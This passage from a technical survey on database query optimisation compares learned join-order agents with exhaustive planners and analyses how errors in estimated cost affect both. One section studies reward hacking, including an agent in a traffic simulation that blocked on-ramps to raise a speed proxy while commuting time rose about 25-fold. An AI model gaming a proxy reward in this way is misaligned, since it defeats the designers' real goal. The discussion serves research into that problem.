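| Network trained on q-error | 2.0 | 100 | 6.4 | 13.7 s |
| Network trained on Flow-Loss | 3.0 | 2,100 | 5.5 | 14.1 s |
| True row counts | 1 | 1 | 4.7 | 13.2 s |

Training a network with Flow-Loss instead of q-error made its row-count estimates less accurate but led to lower-cost plans. These plans ran no faster, because both networks already gave running times within a second of those with true row counts. But on query templates absent from the training data, queries ran up to 1.5 times as fast with Flow-Loss as with q-error, though the gain depended on which templates were used for training and was sometimes zero. On the Join Order Benchmark itself, running times were similar to those with PostgreSQL's own estimates.

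### Adding estimated cost to the reward

A learned agent can also use estimated cost as a hint alongside measured running time. Marcus and Papaemmanouil note that many reinforcement learning algorithms work much better when each action earns a reward, but a plan's running time is known only after the whole plan has run. Reward shaping adds a bonus or penalty at each step to guide the agent, though the agent may learn to pursue the bonuses at the expense of the original goal.

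Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that scores states. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, add to its reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight on rewards one step later. It can be 1 in query optimisation, since every plan has a limited number of joins. Adding up the steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the result for an episode of T steps:

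shaped return = original return + γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

The agent's actions affect which final state it reaches but not where it starts, so the starting state's potential cannot change which policy is best. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that a non-zero potential in a final state can change the best policy, and that setting the potential to zero in every final state prevents this.

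Suppose plans A and B each have two joins, and let the original reward be minus the running time in seconds. Let the potential of a partial plan be minus its estimated cost so far under cost model X. Suppose this estimated cost is 150 after A's first join and 80 after B's.

| | First join | Last join | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, final potential zero | −150 | +150 − 2 | −2 |
| Plan B, final potential zero | −80 | +80 − 3 | −3 |
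| Plan A, final potential −210 | −150 | −60 − 2 | −212 |
| Plan B, final potential −200 | −80 | −120 − 3 | −203 |

If the final potential is zero, the last step cancels the earlier penalties and plan A wins, as it should. If the final potential is minus the plan's estimated cost, the penalties remain and plan B wins. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that what remains at the end only has to be independent of the agent's actions, so the final potential could also be some other constant.

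Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any bonus for moving between states that lacks this form may change the best policy. A bonus that has this form preserves the best policy, but it may not help the agent find that policy sooner, and a misleading potential could slow the agent down. Shaping also still requires measurements, because running time remains part of the reward.

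The guarantee disappears if estimated cost replaces running time. Chen and colleagues use the term reward shaping for the first stage of their method, in which the reward for each step is

C(s_{t+1}) − C(s_t)

with C equal to zero for the empty plan. (Their agent minimises its total reward, so the signs are the other way round.) This looks like a shaping term, but there is no measured running time for it to supplement. The steps add up to the finished plan's estimated cost, so under model X the agent learns to choose plan B. Setting the final potential to zero would not help: every plan would then have a total of zero and the agent would have no reason to prefer any of them. Chen and colleagues rely on a later stage with measured running times to correct the resulting errors.

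### When a proxy is hackable

Reward hacking happens when an agent does well on a proxy reward but badly on the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the average returns of policy π under two reward functions. The two are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

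J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

So one reward function prefers π′ and the other prefers π. If no such pair exists, the reward functions are unhackable.

If the policies are the four that always choose plan A, B, C or D, and the true reward is minus the running time, then all three cost models are hackable. Model X wrongly ranks B above A, model Y ranks D above C, and model Z ranks D above A. But their regrets are 1, 0 and 68 seconds respectively. Skalse and colleagues stress that their definition is strict and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking.

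An unhackable proxy can also cause regret, because the definition permits ties. A cost model that gave every plan a cost of 100 would never rank a slower plan above a faster one, so it would be unhackable. A planner using it might still choose D, with a regret of 68 seconds.

The definition becomes much stricter for agents that choose at random, as most do during training. Suppose a cost model gives plans A, B, C and D costs of 2, 3, 60 and 1,000, which puts every pair in the right order. Compare an agent that always chooses C with one that tosses a coin between A and D.

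| | Average running time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always C | 60 s | 60 |
| A or D, equally often | 36 s | 501 |

The coin-tossing agent is faster on average, but the other agent has a lower average estimated cost. Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If the set includes all random policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. For the choice among these plans, to be unhackable, an informative cost model would have to be a straight-line function of running time, such as 50 per second plus 10.

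The two rewards are still hackable if we consider only policies that nearly maximise the proxy. For example, two agents might each choose A 99% of the time. One chooses B otherwise and averages 2.01 seconds, while the other chooses D and averages 2.68 seconds. Model Y gives the slower agent the lower estimated cost. The difference in running time is only two-thirds of a second, but the definition of hackability ignores its size.

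Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition that accounts for the size of the harm. It starts from a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. A reward function counts as a proxy only if it is positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy produces. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the base policy.

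Suppose the base policy in the example chooses among the four plans at random, which takes 33.75 seconds on average. Model X is a proxy and is not hackable, since it leads to a 3-second plan. Model Z is also a proxy, since its correlation is positive, but it is hackable because it leads to a 70-second plan. Model Y leads to the fastest plan but does not count as a proxy, because its correlation is negative. This definition matches the practical difference between X and Z much better than the stricter one does.

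However, the verdict depends on the base policy. If an existing optimiser chose only plans A and B, equally often, model X would have a correlation of −1 with running time and model Z would have a correlation of 1. Model Z would look perfect on the plans the database had run, but would then choose plan D.

Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in five test environments. The correlation was positive under the base policy in each one, but broke down once they trained an agent on the proxy. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average vehicle speed and the true goal was to reduce commuting time. The agent learned to block the on-ramps so that cars already on the motorway could go faster, and total commuting time was about 25 times as long as with human-like driving.

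They also proved a lower bound on how well a policy π does when its designers can see only the proxy. If r is the correlation under the base policy, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the respective reward. χ² measures how far π departs from the base policy. In the example, always choosing one of four plans instead of picking at random gives χ² = 3. For model X, the bound guarantees that plan B takes at most 3.12 seconds, close to its actual 3 seconds. For model Z, the bound is 96 seconds, which is too loose to rule out a slow plan.

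The guarantee weakens as the number of plans grows. Always choosing one of the 518,918,400 join trees for nine tables, instead of picking at random, gives a χ² of about 519 million. Even with a correlation of 0.9999, the chosen plan's cost would have to be more than 300 standard deviations below average before the bound guaranteed any improvement. An agent that stays close to an existing optimiser has a much smaller χ², so Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising departures from the base policy. In all five environments, the agent did better than the base policy when the penalty was suitable.

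*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a way to correct a proxy using feedback, and proves that the corrected reward is not hackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' weaker definition.

### Rescaling the reward across queries

Even with a perfectly accurate cost model, designers must choose how to turn costs into rewards. For example, ReJOIN uses the reciprocal of the cost, while Krishnan and colleagues use summed costs. Both rewards rank the plans for a single query in the same order, but they can rank agents that serve many queries differently. Such agents usually have to accept worse plans for some queries, and the form of the reward affects which ones.

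Suppose two agents each face a short query, whose best plan takes 1 second, and a long query, whose best plan takes 100 seconds. Agent S finds the best plan for the short query, and agent L finds the best plan for the long one. Suppose also that estimated cost is exactly proportional to running time, so the table can give both in seconds.

| | Agent S | Agent L | Preferred agent |
|---|---|---|---|
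| Short query | 1 s | 2 s | |
| Long query | 150 s | 100 s | |
| Total time | 151 s | 102 s | L |
| Average of 1/time | 0.503 | 0.255 | S |
| Average slowdown relative to the best plan | 1.25 | 1.5 | S |

Summing seconds gives most weight to slow queries, where there is more time to save, whereas averaging reciprocals, as ReJOIN's reward does with estimated costs, favours low-cost queries. Agent S would still lead on the average of reciprocals even if its plan for the long query took 10,000 seconds.

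Training on the logarithm of running time is a compromise. Halving a query's time adds the same amount to the reward whether the query is short or long. This ranks agents by the product of their running times, which is 1 × 150 = 150 for agent S and 2 × 100 = 200 for agent L, so agent S ranks higher because its product is lower. If agent S took 10,000 seconds on the long query, agent L would rank higher. Total time is the natural measure for somebody who pays for the machine by the hour. Relative slowdown may matter more to users who run short queries all day and notice when one takes twice as long as usual.

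## How exhaustive planners respond to errors in estimated cost

An exhaustive planner returns the plan with the lowest estimated cost, whether the estimate is low because the plan is fast or because the estimate is wrong. Searching more thoroughly does not help distinguish these cases, because the search uses the same estimates.

The planner also repeats its mistakes. Wu, Wang and colleagues assume that an optimiser called twice with the same settings returns the same plan, except when PostgreSQL uses its randomised search for queries with many tables. If a company runs the same sales query every morning and the planner picks a nine-second plan over a four-second one, the query takes five extra seconds every morning until the data, the statistics or the settings change.

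### The winner's curse

Even if estimates are too high as often as they are too low, the estimate for the chosen plan tends to be too low. The planner compares many plans and picks the one with the lowest estimated cost, so a plan is more likely to be picked if its cost is underestimated. This effect is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the value of the prize.

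Suppose that N plans all have the same true cost c, and that the estimate for plan i is

estimate = c × 2^(zᵢ)

where each zᵢ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About two-thirds of the estimates then lie between half and twice the true cost, so a typical error is a factor of 2. The planner picks the plan with the lowest z. Among ten draws the lowest averages −1.54, so the winner's estimate is about 2^(−1.54) = 0.34 of its true cost. The more plans the planner compares, the lower this share becomes.

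| Plans compared | Average of the lowest z | Winner's estimate as a share of its true cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.54 | 0.34 |
| 100 | −2.51 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | −3.24 | 0.11 |

The regret is still zero, because all the plans have the same true cost. The winner's curse makes estimated cost a poor forecast of the chosen plan's performance, but that alone does not make the choice worse. The effect is also smaller for real queries than in the table. Different plans for a query share many subplans, so their errors are partly the same, and an error that multiplies every plan's estimate by the same factor does not change their ranking.

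When plans differ in true cost, comparing more of them usually helps, even though the chosen plan's estimate becomes less accurate. Suppose that true costs vary by a typical factor of 4 and that the estimation errors are independent of them. With 10 plans, the one with the lowest estimate costs about 15% as much as a typical plan, and its estimate is 62% of its true cost. With 1,000 plans, the estimate is only 37% of the true cost, but the chosen plan costs 1.8% as much as a typical one, or about an eighth as much as the plan chosen from 10.

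### When some estimates are less reliable than others

That result depends on every plan's estimate being equally reliable. Suppose instead that a query has ten plans that cost 100, with exact estimates, and 100 plans that cost 400, with estimates typically off by a factor of 2. Each unreliable estimate has a 2.3% chance of falling below 100, a quarter of the plan's true cost, so the risk of choosing a bad plan grows with the number of such estimates. The lowest of the 100 is about 0.18 × 400, or roughly 70, so the planner usually picks a plan that costs 400.

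| Number of unreliable plans | Chance that the planner picks one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% |

In this example, the planner does worse because its estimates for the ten good plans are exact. If those estimates were as unreliable as the others, the lowest of the ten would be about 34, and the planner would pick one of the 100 bad plans less than a tenth of the time.

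In real databases, estimates based on little information are often too low as well as unreliable. Markl, Megiddo and colleagues (2005), in *Consistently Estimating the Selectivity of Conjuncts of Predicates*, observed that this biases optimisers towards the plans they have the least information about, and called the problem "fleeing from knowledge to ignorance". It occurs because the optimiser assumes that conditions are independent when it has no statistics on how they combine.

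For example, suppose a query asks for Hondas that were built in Ohio and sold by a Honda dealer, from a table of a million cars. Each of the three conditions alone keeps 10% of the cars. Of the 100,000 Hondas, 50,000 were built in Ohio and 80,000 came from a Honda dealer. If the database has a joint statistic for make and place of manufacture but none for make and dealer, it compares these numbers:

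| Conditions applied first | Estimated rows | True rows |
|---|---|---|
| Honda, built in Ohio | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Honda, sold by a Honda dealer | 10,000 | 80,000 |

The optimiser starts with make and dealer, which leaves more rows to process.

Collecting the missing statistic may not help, because with both joint statistics the optimiser could estimate the number of cars that meet all three conditions as either 50,000 × 0.1 = 5,000 or 80,000 × 0.1 = 8,000. To avoid this conflict, IBM's DB2 database applied one joint statistic and then ignored others that overlapped with it. The estimate for make and dealer would then go back to 10,000. Markl and colleagues instead used the principle of maximum entropy, which chooses the distribution that fits all the known statistics and otherwise assumes as little as possible. In the example it gives 100,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 40,000 cars. The method improved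 row estimates by orders of magnitude in a prototype of DB2, but Leis and colleagues note that it takes a lot of computation and is hard to apply to arbitrary join queries.

Guy Lohman's 2014 essay *Is Query Optimization a "Solved" Problem?* describes a similar failure at an American insurance company. A query that ran in seconds took more than an hour after somebody added one condition. The condition was on a code built from parts of the policyholder's name, postcode and social security number. The query already had conditions on all of those, so the new one removed no further rows, but the optimiser divided its row estimate by ten million.

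Lohman argues that underestimates do much more harm than overestimates. The four plans in the previous section, which take 2, 3, 60 and 70 seconds, illustrate this. If the planner overestimates the cost of the fastest plan by enough and gets the others right, it chooses the second-fastest and loses one second. If it underestimates the cost of the slowest plan by enough, it chooses that plan and loses 68 seconds.

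Feedback can also make a planner favour plans for which it has less data. IBM's Learning Optimizer (LEO) compared estimated row counts with the true counts after queries had run. Correcting an underestimate raised the estimated cost of the executed plan, while plans that had not run kept their low estimates. The planner could then switch to one of those, even if it was slower. If all the remaining estimates are too low, the planner stops switching only when a measured plan has a lower cost than every remaining estimate, and that plan is the best. But the database may have to run many slow plans first, and it may never try a fast plan whose estimate is too high.

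*Is it Bigger than a Breadbox* (2025) describes LiteCard, an estimator that learns row counts from past queries. For one query, LiteCard had no history for some subqueries and used PostgreSQL's estimates for those. With this mixture of better estimates and PostgreSQL's underestimates, the planner chose a much slower plan than it did with PostgreSQL's estimates alone.

| Source of row counts | Running time |
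|---|---|
| PostgreSQL alone | 171 s |
| LiteCard mixed with PostgreSQL | 3,400 s |
| The same mixture, with PostgreSQL's bias corrected | 141 s |
| True row counts | 133 s |

The correction raised PostgreSQL's estimates to allow for their usual bias. It only needs to make estimates from the two sources comparable, even if individual estimates remain inaccurate. Mixing estimates in this way remains risky because PostgreSQL's bias depends on the number of joins. *Bespoke-Card* (2026), which presents estimators generated for particular workloads, found that PostgreSQL's estimates still fall further below the true counts as queries join more tables.

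### Whether a less thorough search is safer

A less thorough search compares fewer plans, so it has fewer chances to find one whose cost is underestimated, but also fewer chances to find a good one. The salary query from Krishnan and colleagues shows that either effect can be larger. The exhaustive planner joins Emp to Pos first, and greedy search joins Sal to Pos first. The table shows the cost of each plan if one estimate were wrong.

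| | Exhaustive planner pays | Greedy search pays |
|---|---|---|
| All estimates are right | 110 | 140 |
| Joining Emp to Pos really costs 160 | 170 | 140 |
| Joining Sal to Pos really costs 160 | 110 | 210 |

In the second row, greedy search does better by luck, because it avoids the underestimated join for a reason unrelated to the error. In the third row, the underestimated join is the one that greedy search picks first. If the two errors are equally likely, the average cost is 140 for the exhaustive planner and 175 for greedy search.

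Leis and colleagues compared exhaustive search, greedy search and a random method on the Join Order Benchmark. The random method generates 1,000 plans and keeps the one with the lowest estimated cost. Each method chose plans once with PostgreSQL's estimated row counts and once with the true ones. Running all the plans would have taken too long, so they recalculated each chosen plan's cost with the true row counts, using their simple row-counting formula. The table gives their 2018 figures, which correct a data-handling mistake in the original paper. A value of 1 means the plan costs the same as the best plan available with those indexes.

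| | Estimated counts: median | 95th percentile | Worst | True counts: median | 95th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Few indexes** | | | | | | |
| Exhaustive | 1.03 | 1.69 | 4.79 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Greedy | 1.13 | 1.84 | 2.36 | 1.06 | 1.43 | 1.97 |
| Best of 1,000 random plans | 1.05 | 7.99 | 42.4 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| **Many indexes** | | | | | | |
| Exhaustive | 1.42 | 15.3 | 35.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
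| Greedy | 2.04 | 20.3 | 136 | 1.21 | 4.69 | 21.0 |
| Best of 1,000 random plans | 2.10 | 77.6 | 3,303 | 1.08 | 9.82 | 26.2 |

With many indexes, exhaustive search did best on every measure, even with wrong row counts. With few indexes, it did better than greedy search at the median and the 95th percentile, but its worst plan was about twice as bad. Exhaustive search therefore seems worth keeping on this benchmark, but it matters less than good estimates. With many indexes, greedy search with true row counts found better plans than exhaustive search with estimated ones.

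The comparison uses cost calculated from true row counts as a substitute for running time, which is less reasonable for data on disk than for data in memory.

### Choosing plans that are less risky

A planner can keep its search exhaustive but avoid plans that would be very slow if an estimate were wrong. PostgreSQL compares only estimated costs, so it would choose a nested loop with a cost of 1,000,000 over a hash join with a cost of 1,000,001. Without an index, a nested loop's work grows with the product of its two input sizes, while a hash join's grows roughly with their sum. If the planner underestimates the input sizes, the nested loop can therefore be far slower than the hash join, even though its estimated cost was lower by one part in a million.

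Leis and colleagues guarded against estimation errors by turning off nested-loop joins that don't use an index, and no query in their test became slower. They also recommend hedging more generally by considering how uncertain each estimate is.

*Analyzing Query Optimizer Performance in the Presence and Absence of Cardinality Estimates* (Datta, Tsan and colleagues, 2023) notes that in-memory databases such as DuckDB and Heavy.AI often plan with few or no row estimates, and that their performance does not necessarily suffer.

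A conventional optimiser picks one value for each unknown quantity, usually its average, and finds the plan with the lowest cost for those values. *Least expected cost query optimization* (1999) proposes allowing for uncertainty by giving each unknown quantity a probability distribution, calculating every plan's average cost over those distributions, and picking the plan with the lowest average.

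Suppose a join's input has 1,000 rows with a probability of 80% and 10,000 rows with a probability of 20%. A hash join costs 1,000 if its lookup table fits in memory, which has room for 5,000 rows, and 9,000 if it does not. A merge join costs 2,000 either way. The average input is 2,800 rows, which would fit in memory, so a conventional optimiser picks the hash join. But the hash join's expected cost is

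0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 9,000 = 2,600

so the merge join has the lowest expected cost. Choosing it doubles the cost four times out of five, in exchange for avoiding the cost of 9,000 the rest of the time. The difference between the two methods comes from the jump in cost when memory runs out. If every plan's cost were a straight-line function of the row count, planning for the average count would give the same answer as averaging the costs.

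If the distribution over possible values and the cost formula are both accurate, the plan with the lowest expected cost does at least as well on average as any plan chosen for a single set of values. The right distribution is hard to find, however. An optimiser with no record that every Accord is a Honda probably also lacks the information to judge how wrong its estimate for Honda Accords might be. The method also needs more computation, since the optimiser has to evaluate plans for many possible values. If conditions such as available memory can change during a query, the optimiser needs probabilities for whole sequences of values.

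### Upper bounds on row counts

Another defence is to replace the row estimate with an upper bound on the true count. Estimators that do this are called pessimistic. One example, *LpBound* (2025), calculates its bounds from how often each value occurs in the columns that a query joins.

One bound of this type multiplies two square roots. For each table, square the number of times each value occurs, add the squares and take the square root. The product of the two results is an upper bound on the size of the join. Suppose two tables have six rows each, and their shared column has three values, which occur 4, 1 and 1 times in each table. The bound is

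√(4² + 1² + 1²) × √(4² + 1² + 1²) = 18

PostgreSQL's basic formula gives 6 × 6 / 3 = 12, whichever values are frequent.

| | True rows | PostgreSQL's formula | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same value is frequent in both tables | 16 + 1 + 1 = 18 | 12 | 18 |
| A different value is frequent in each table | 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 | 12 | 18 |

The bound is exact when the frequent values coincide, the case where the formula gives an underestimate. When they don't coincide, the bound is twice the true count and the formula is closer. Upper bounds also reverse the effect of missing information. The less information an optimiser has about a result, the higher the bound it must use, so plans it has little information about get high estimated costs.

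*LpBound* reports that PostgreSQL, when given the paper's upper bounds on row counts, found plans at least as good as those it found with the true counts. This is possible because the cost formula has errors of its own, and high row counts probably steer PostgreSQL away from risky operators. On one query, estimates from an unnamed commercial database led to a plan more than 3,000 times slower than the plans from other estimators. On another, PostgreSQL's own estimates led to a plan four times slower. But traditional estimators did better than the bounds on faster queries, where there is little risk to avoid and caution can add more time than it saves.

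An estimator can also tend to overestimate without guaranteeing an upper bound. *Sketched Sum-Product Networks for Joins* (2025) describes one that produces several estimates and takes the highest instead of the median. To combine conditions on a table, it uses the fraction of rows that meet the strictest condition, whereas a conventional estimator would multiply the fractions. If 1% of a million cars are Honda Accords, it correctly estimates 10,000 Honda Accords. If 10% of the cars are Hondas and 10% are red, and colour is independent of make, it estimates 100,000 red Hondas when there are 10,000. The reasoning is that an overestimate usually leads to a plan slightly slower than the best one, while an underestimate can lead to an extremely slow one.

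### Changing the plan during execution

A database can also correct its estimates while a query runs. Under re-optimisation, it executes part of the plan, counts the rows, and replans the rest. In the earlier example of repairs to Honda Accords, it would find 20,000 rows where it had estimated 200. It could then replace the next nested loop with a hash join, as an adaptive join does, but it could also reorder the remaining joins.

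Kuiper, in *Exploring query re-optimization in a modern database system*, tested re-optimization in DuckDB on the Join Order Benchmark. Simple versions cut the total cost of the plans by up to 44%, but running time by only up to 20%. The overhead of stopping to plan again probably explains part of the difference.

Re-optimisation cannot recover the time already spent on a bad first step. It may also have the same problem as LEO. The size of an intermediate result is exact once the database has counted its rows, but the estimates for other joins may still be too low. The new plan could favour those joins only because of these underestimates.

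Most queries do not need re-optimisation, so any overhead it adds matters. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Re-optimization* (2019) points out that a small number of very slow plans accounts for much of the lost time. Leis and colleagues note that conventional optimisers already work so well in many cases that even a limited overhead can keep a new technique out of commercial systems. Some forms of adaptation with less overhead have become widespread. For example, a distributed database can decide during a query whether to copy a small table to every machine or to divide both tables among the machines.

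Recent research also tries to make the join order matter less. Much of it builds on an algorithm that Mihalis Yannakakis published in 1981, which removes rows that cannot contribute to the result before joining the tables. For a large class of queries, this keeps the intermediate results from growing far beyond the size of the inputs and the final result, however wrong the row estimates are. But the algorithm reads the input twice, so on many queries it is slower than an ordinary plan with the right join order. Newer versions reduce this overhead by discarding rows with fast approximate filters, although they still run fastest when the join order is good.

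## How learned agents respond to the same errors

An agent trained on estimated cost can choose a bad plan because the cost model is inaccurate about how fast the plan will run, or because the agent mispredicts the cost model's estimate. An exhaustive planner calculates each estimate instead of predicting it, so only the cost model's errors affect it. The agent's additional errors usually lead to worse plans, although they can occasionally lead it to avoid a plan whose estimated cost is far too low.

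### ReJOIN: learning from finished plans

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Join Order Enumeration* (Marcus and Papaemmanouil, 2018) describes ReJOIN, an agent trained with a policy gradient method. A neural network takes a description of the query and of the joins made so far, and gives each possible next join a probability. The agent samples a join from these probabilities and repeats this until the join order is complete. PostgreSQL then chooses the operators and access paths and calculates the plan's cost, and the agent's reward is the reciprocal of that cost.

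Training makes the joins in high-reward plans more probable. In the salary query, let p be the probability that the agent starts by joining Emp to Pos. Its average reward is

p/110 + (1 − p)/140

which rises by about 0.0019 for each unit increase in p, so training increases p. The agent does not know the two costs in advance and has to estimate this slope from the plans it has tried. With eight joins and a single reward at the end, it needs many plans to work out which join made a plan expensive.

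Marcus and Papaemmanouil trained ReJOIN on 103 of the 113 queries in the Join Order Benchmark, drawn repeatedly. Its plans were very poor at first, but matched the cost of PostgreSQL's after about 8,000 queries (nearly 9,000 according to their 2019 paper). After 10,000 queries, or about three hours, ReJOIN's plans cost 20% less on average than PostgreSQL's. ReJOIN chose only the join order, which is a fairly narrow task. When Marcus and Papaemmanouil extended it to choose operators and access paths as well, the agent was no better than random choice after 72 hours of training.

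The test set had ten queries, four of them variants of one structure. The estimated cost of ReJOIN's plans was again 20% lower than that of PostgreSQL's on average, and the worst plan's was 2% higher. All ten plans ran at least as fast as PostgreSQL's. Picking the plan with the lowest estimated cost from 100 partly random join orders gave worse results, so ReJOIN had learned something useful.

An agent can beat a planner on the planner's own cost model only if the planner's search is incomplete. Marcus and Papaemmanouil describe PostgreSQL's search as greedy, although PostgreSQL normally searches almost exhaustively for queries that join up to about a dozen tables. Whichever search PostgreSQL used in the experiment, ReJOIN's lower estimated costs came from plans that this search had missed, so they are not evidence that ReJOIN coped better with errors in the cost model.

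### DQ: learning from a planner's own tables

Krishnan and colleagues used Q-learning to train their agent, DQ, to predict the total cost of making a join and then completing the plan optimally. Dynamic programming already calculates such costs for every set of tables it considers, so DQ can learn from the planner's records instead of trying plans itself. If the cheapest plan for four tables joins A to B, then adds C and then D, it provides three training examples, one for each join. The records also contain the best plans for smaller sets of tables, which provide more examples. One query with 18 tables yielded up to 600,000 training examples.

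DQ therefore needed only about 80 training queries, and training took less than ten minutes. Krishnan and colleagues compare this with ReJOIN's 8,000 queries and describe DQ as about a hundred times more data-efficient. However, the two figures aren't directly comparable, because ReJOIN drew its 8,000 queries from a set of 103 and got one reward each time, while a single query could give DQ thousands of examples. DQ also needs a planner to learn from. For queries with more than ten tables, that planner switched to greedy search partway through because dynamic programming would have taken too long.

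Krishnan and colleagues tested DQ on the Join Order Benchmark under three cost models. One describes a database held in memory with fast index lookups. Another adds the cost of writing data to disk when a hash join runs out of memory. The third lets hash joins reuse lookup tables that earlier joins have built. Costs in the table are scaled so that the plan from exhaustive search has a cost of 1. Left-deep search considers only plans that add one database table at a time.

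| | In memory: mean | Worst | Limited memory: mean | Worst | Reused tables: mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DQ | 1.32 | 3.11 | 1.68 | 11.64 | 1.91 | 13.14 |
| Left-deep search | 1.08 | 2.14 | 7.31 | 65.45 | 4.21 | 35.91 |
| Best of 1,000 random plans | 23.87 | 405.04 | 51.84 | 416.18 | 16.74 | 211.13 |

Left-deep search did better than DQ under the in-memory model, where adding one table at a time is nearly always good enough. Under the other two models it missed much lower-cost plans, and DQ's plans had far lower costs both on average and in the worst case. DQ adapts to whichever cost model provides its training data, which helps if the model is accurate. If the model is wrong, DQ learns to produce plans that suit the model's errors.

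### Judging an agent by cost or by running time

No agent can beat exhaustive search on estimated cost, because exhaustive search always returns the plan with the lowest estimate. A test scored on estimated cost can measure how well an agent has learned its reward and how much planning time it saves, but showing that its plans are better requires measuring their running time.

*Park* (Mao, Negi and colleagues, 2019) is a platform for testing reinforcement learning on twelve tasks in computer systems. In the query optimisation task, the reward can be either estimated cost or measured running time. Mao, Negi and colleagues used estimated cost in their own test, with a cost model based on the limited-memory one from the DQ experiments. They trained a standard deep Q-learning agent (DQN) on half of the Join Order Benchmark and tested it on the rest.

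The DQN did not settle on a stable policy within 300,000 actions. DQ did much better under a similar cost model, with a mean cost of 1.68 times the optimum. A likely reason is that DQ learned from the best subplans in a planner's records, while the DQN had to discover good joins by trial and error. DQ also had more training queries, so the comparison is not exact.

Krishnan and colleagues built DQ into PostgreSQL and into Spark, a system that processes data on many machines, and measured running times. In both cases, DQ learned only from each system's own estimated costs. On the Join Order Benchmark, queries ran 14% faster on average with DQ's plans than with PostgreSQL's. On 97 queries from TPC-DS, DQ's plans were on average as fast as Spark's.

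The 14% gain is hard to interpret. If PostgreSQL's search found the lowest-cost plans, DQ's faster plans must have had equal or higher estimated costs, and they were faster only because the cost model ranked them wrongly. DQ had no information about running time, so it could not have predicted which departures from PostgreSQL's choices would run faster. If PostgreSQL's search was incomplete, DQ may have found some plans with lower estimated costs. The result on Spark suggests that the gain does not carry over to every system.

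Learning from estimated cost can also reproduce a planner's mistakes. For one query on which PostgreSQL's cost model was especially misleading, PostgreSQL's plan took 70.0 seconds and DQ's took 60.1. DQ found a plan about three times as fast only after further training on measured running times.

### What the network does to the errors

A cost model treats each query separately, while a network fits one function to many queries, which can average out errors that differ from query to query. Suppose the same join appears in 25 similar queries with the same true cost, and each estimate is independently off by a typical factor of 2. A network that averages the logarithms of the 25 estimates reduces the typical error to a factor of 2^(1/√25), or about 1.15. Among 100 equally good plans with estimates of that quality, the lowest estimate would average 71% of the true cost, compared with 18% for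 the original estimates.

However, many errors in estimated cost are not independent. If an optimiser treats make and model as unrelated, it underestimates the number of Honda Accords by a factor of ten in every query, and the average of 25 such estimates is just as wrong. Averaging therefore helps least with errors caused by correlations between columns, which include many of the largest errors.

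A network's input can also leave out real differences between queries. ReJOIN's input records whether a query filters on a column but not how many rows the filter leaves. Two queries that filter the same columns by different values have the same input, so the network gives them the same join probabilities even if their best plans differ. DQ's input includes the planner's estimate of the fraction of rows that each filter keeps. These estimates help distinguish such queries, but they also pass their errors on to the network.

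The clearest advantage of a trained network is planning speed. For a query whose nine tables are linked by eight join conditions with no loops, DQ scores eight possible joins at the first step, seven at the next and so on, for a total of 36, or a few times that number if it also chooses operators. Planning is amortised, because the search happens mostly during training and later queries reuse what the network has learned. DQ planned an 18-table query 250 times faster than Spark's own optimiser, which took 1,000 seconds, and its average speed-up over all the TPC-DS queries was 3.6 times. In PostgreSQL, DQ planned the largest queries up to three times as fast but was slower on small ones, where evaluating the network takes longer than an ordinary search.

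The speed comes with worse plans for unfamiliar queries. Krishnan and colleagues varied DQ's training queries and measured the cost of its plans under the in-memory model.

| Training queries | Mean cost relative to exhaustive search |
|---|---|
| 80 chosen at random from the benchmark | 1.32 |
| The 82 with at most nine tables | 1.61 |
| The 72 with at most eight tables | 9.95 |
| 80 with random joins and filters from the same database | 4.16 |

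In the second and third rows, DQ planned only queries larger than any it had trained on. It did quite well after training on queries with up to nine tables, but leaving ten of those queries out of the training set raised the cost of its plans about sixfold. Krishnan and colleagues explain that DQ learns efficient ways to join small groups of tables and does badly when the training queries do not cover the groups it needs. An exhaustive planner does not have this problem, because it can apply its formula to any join.

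Training on a planner's best subplans may also give a network too few examples of bad ones to predict their cost. DQ's training can include occasional random joins to counter this.

Mao and colleagues suggest that agents like their DQN might benefit from an explicit search, which would use the value network to compare many plans instead of committing to one join at a time. But choosing the lowest of many predictions reintroduces the winner's curse, which now applies to the network's errors as well as the cost model's. A wider search includes more plans that are unlike the training data, and the network's predictions for a few of these are likely to be much too low.

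Q-learning has a milder form of the same problem even without a wider search, because its training target includes the lowest predicted cost among the possible next joins. Suppose ten next joins would each lead to a remaining cost of 100, and the network's predictions are typically off by 20. The lowest prediction averages 100 − 1.54 × 20, or about 69. The target for the previous join is then about 31 too low on average, and further training can pass this error back to earlier joins.

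### Whether imperfect optimisation protects against a wrong reward

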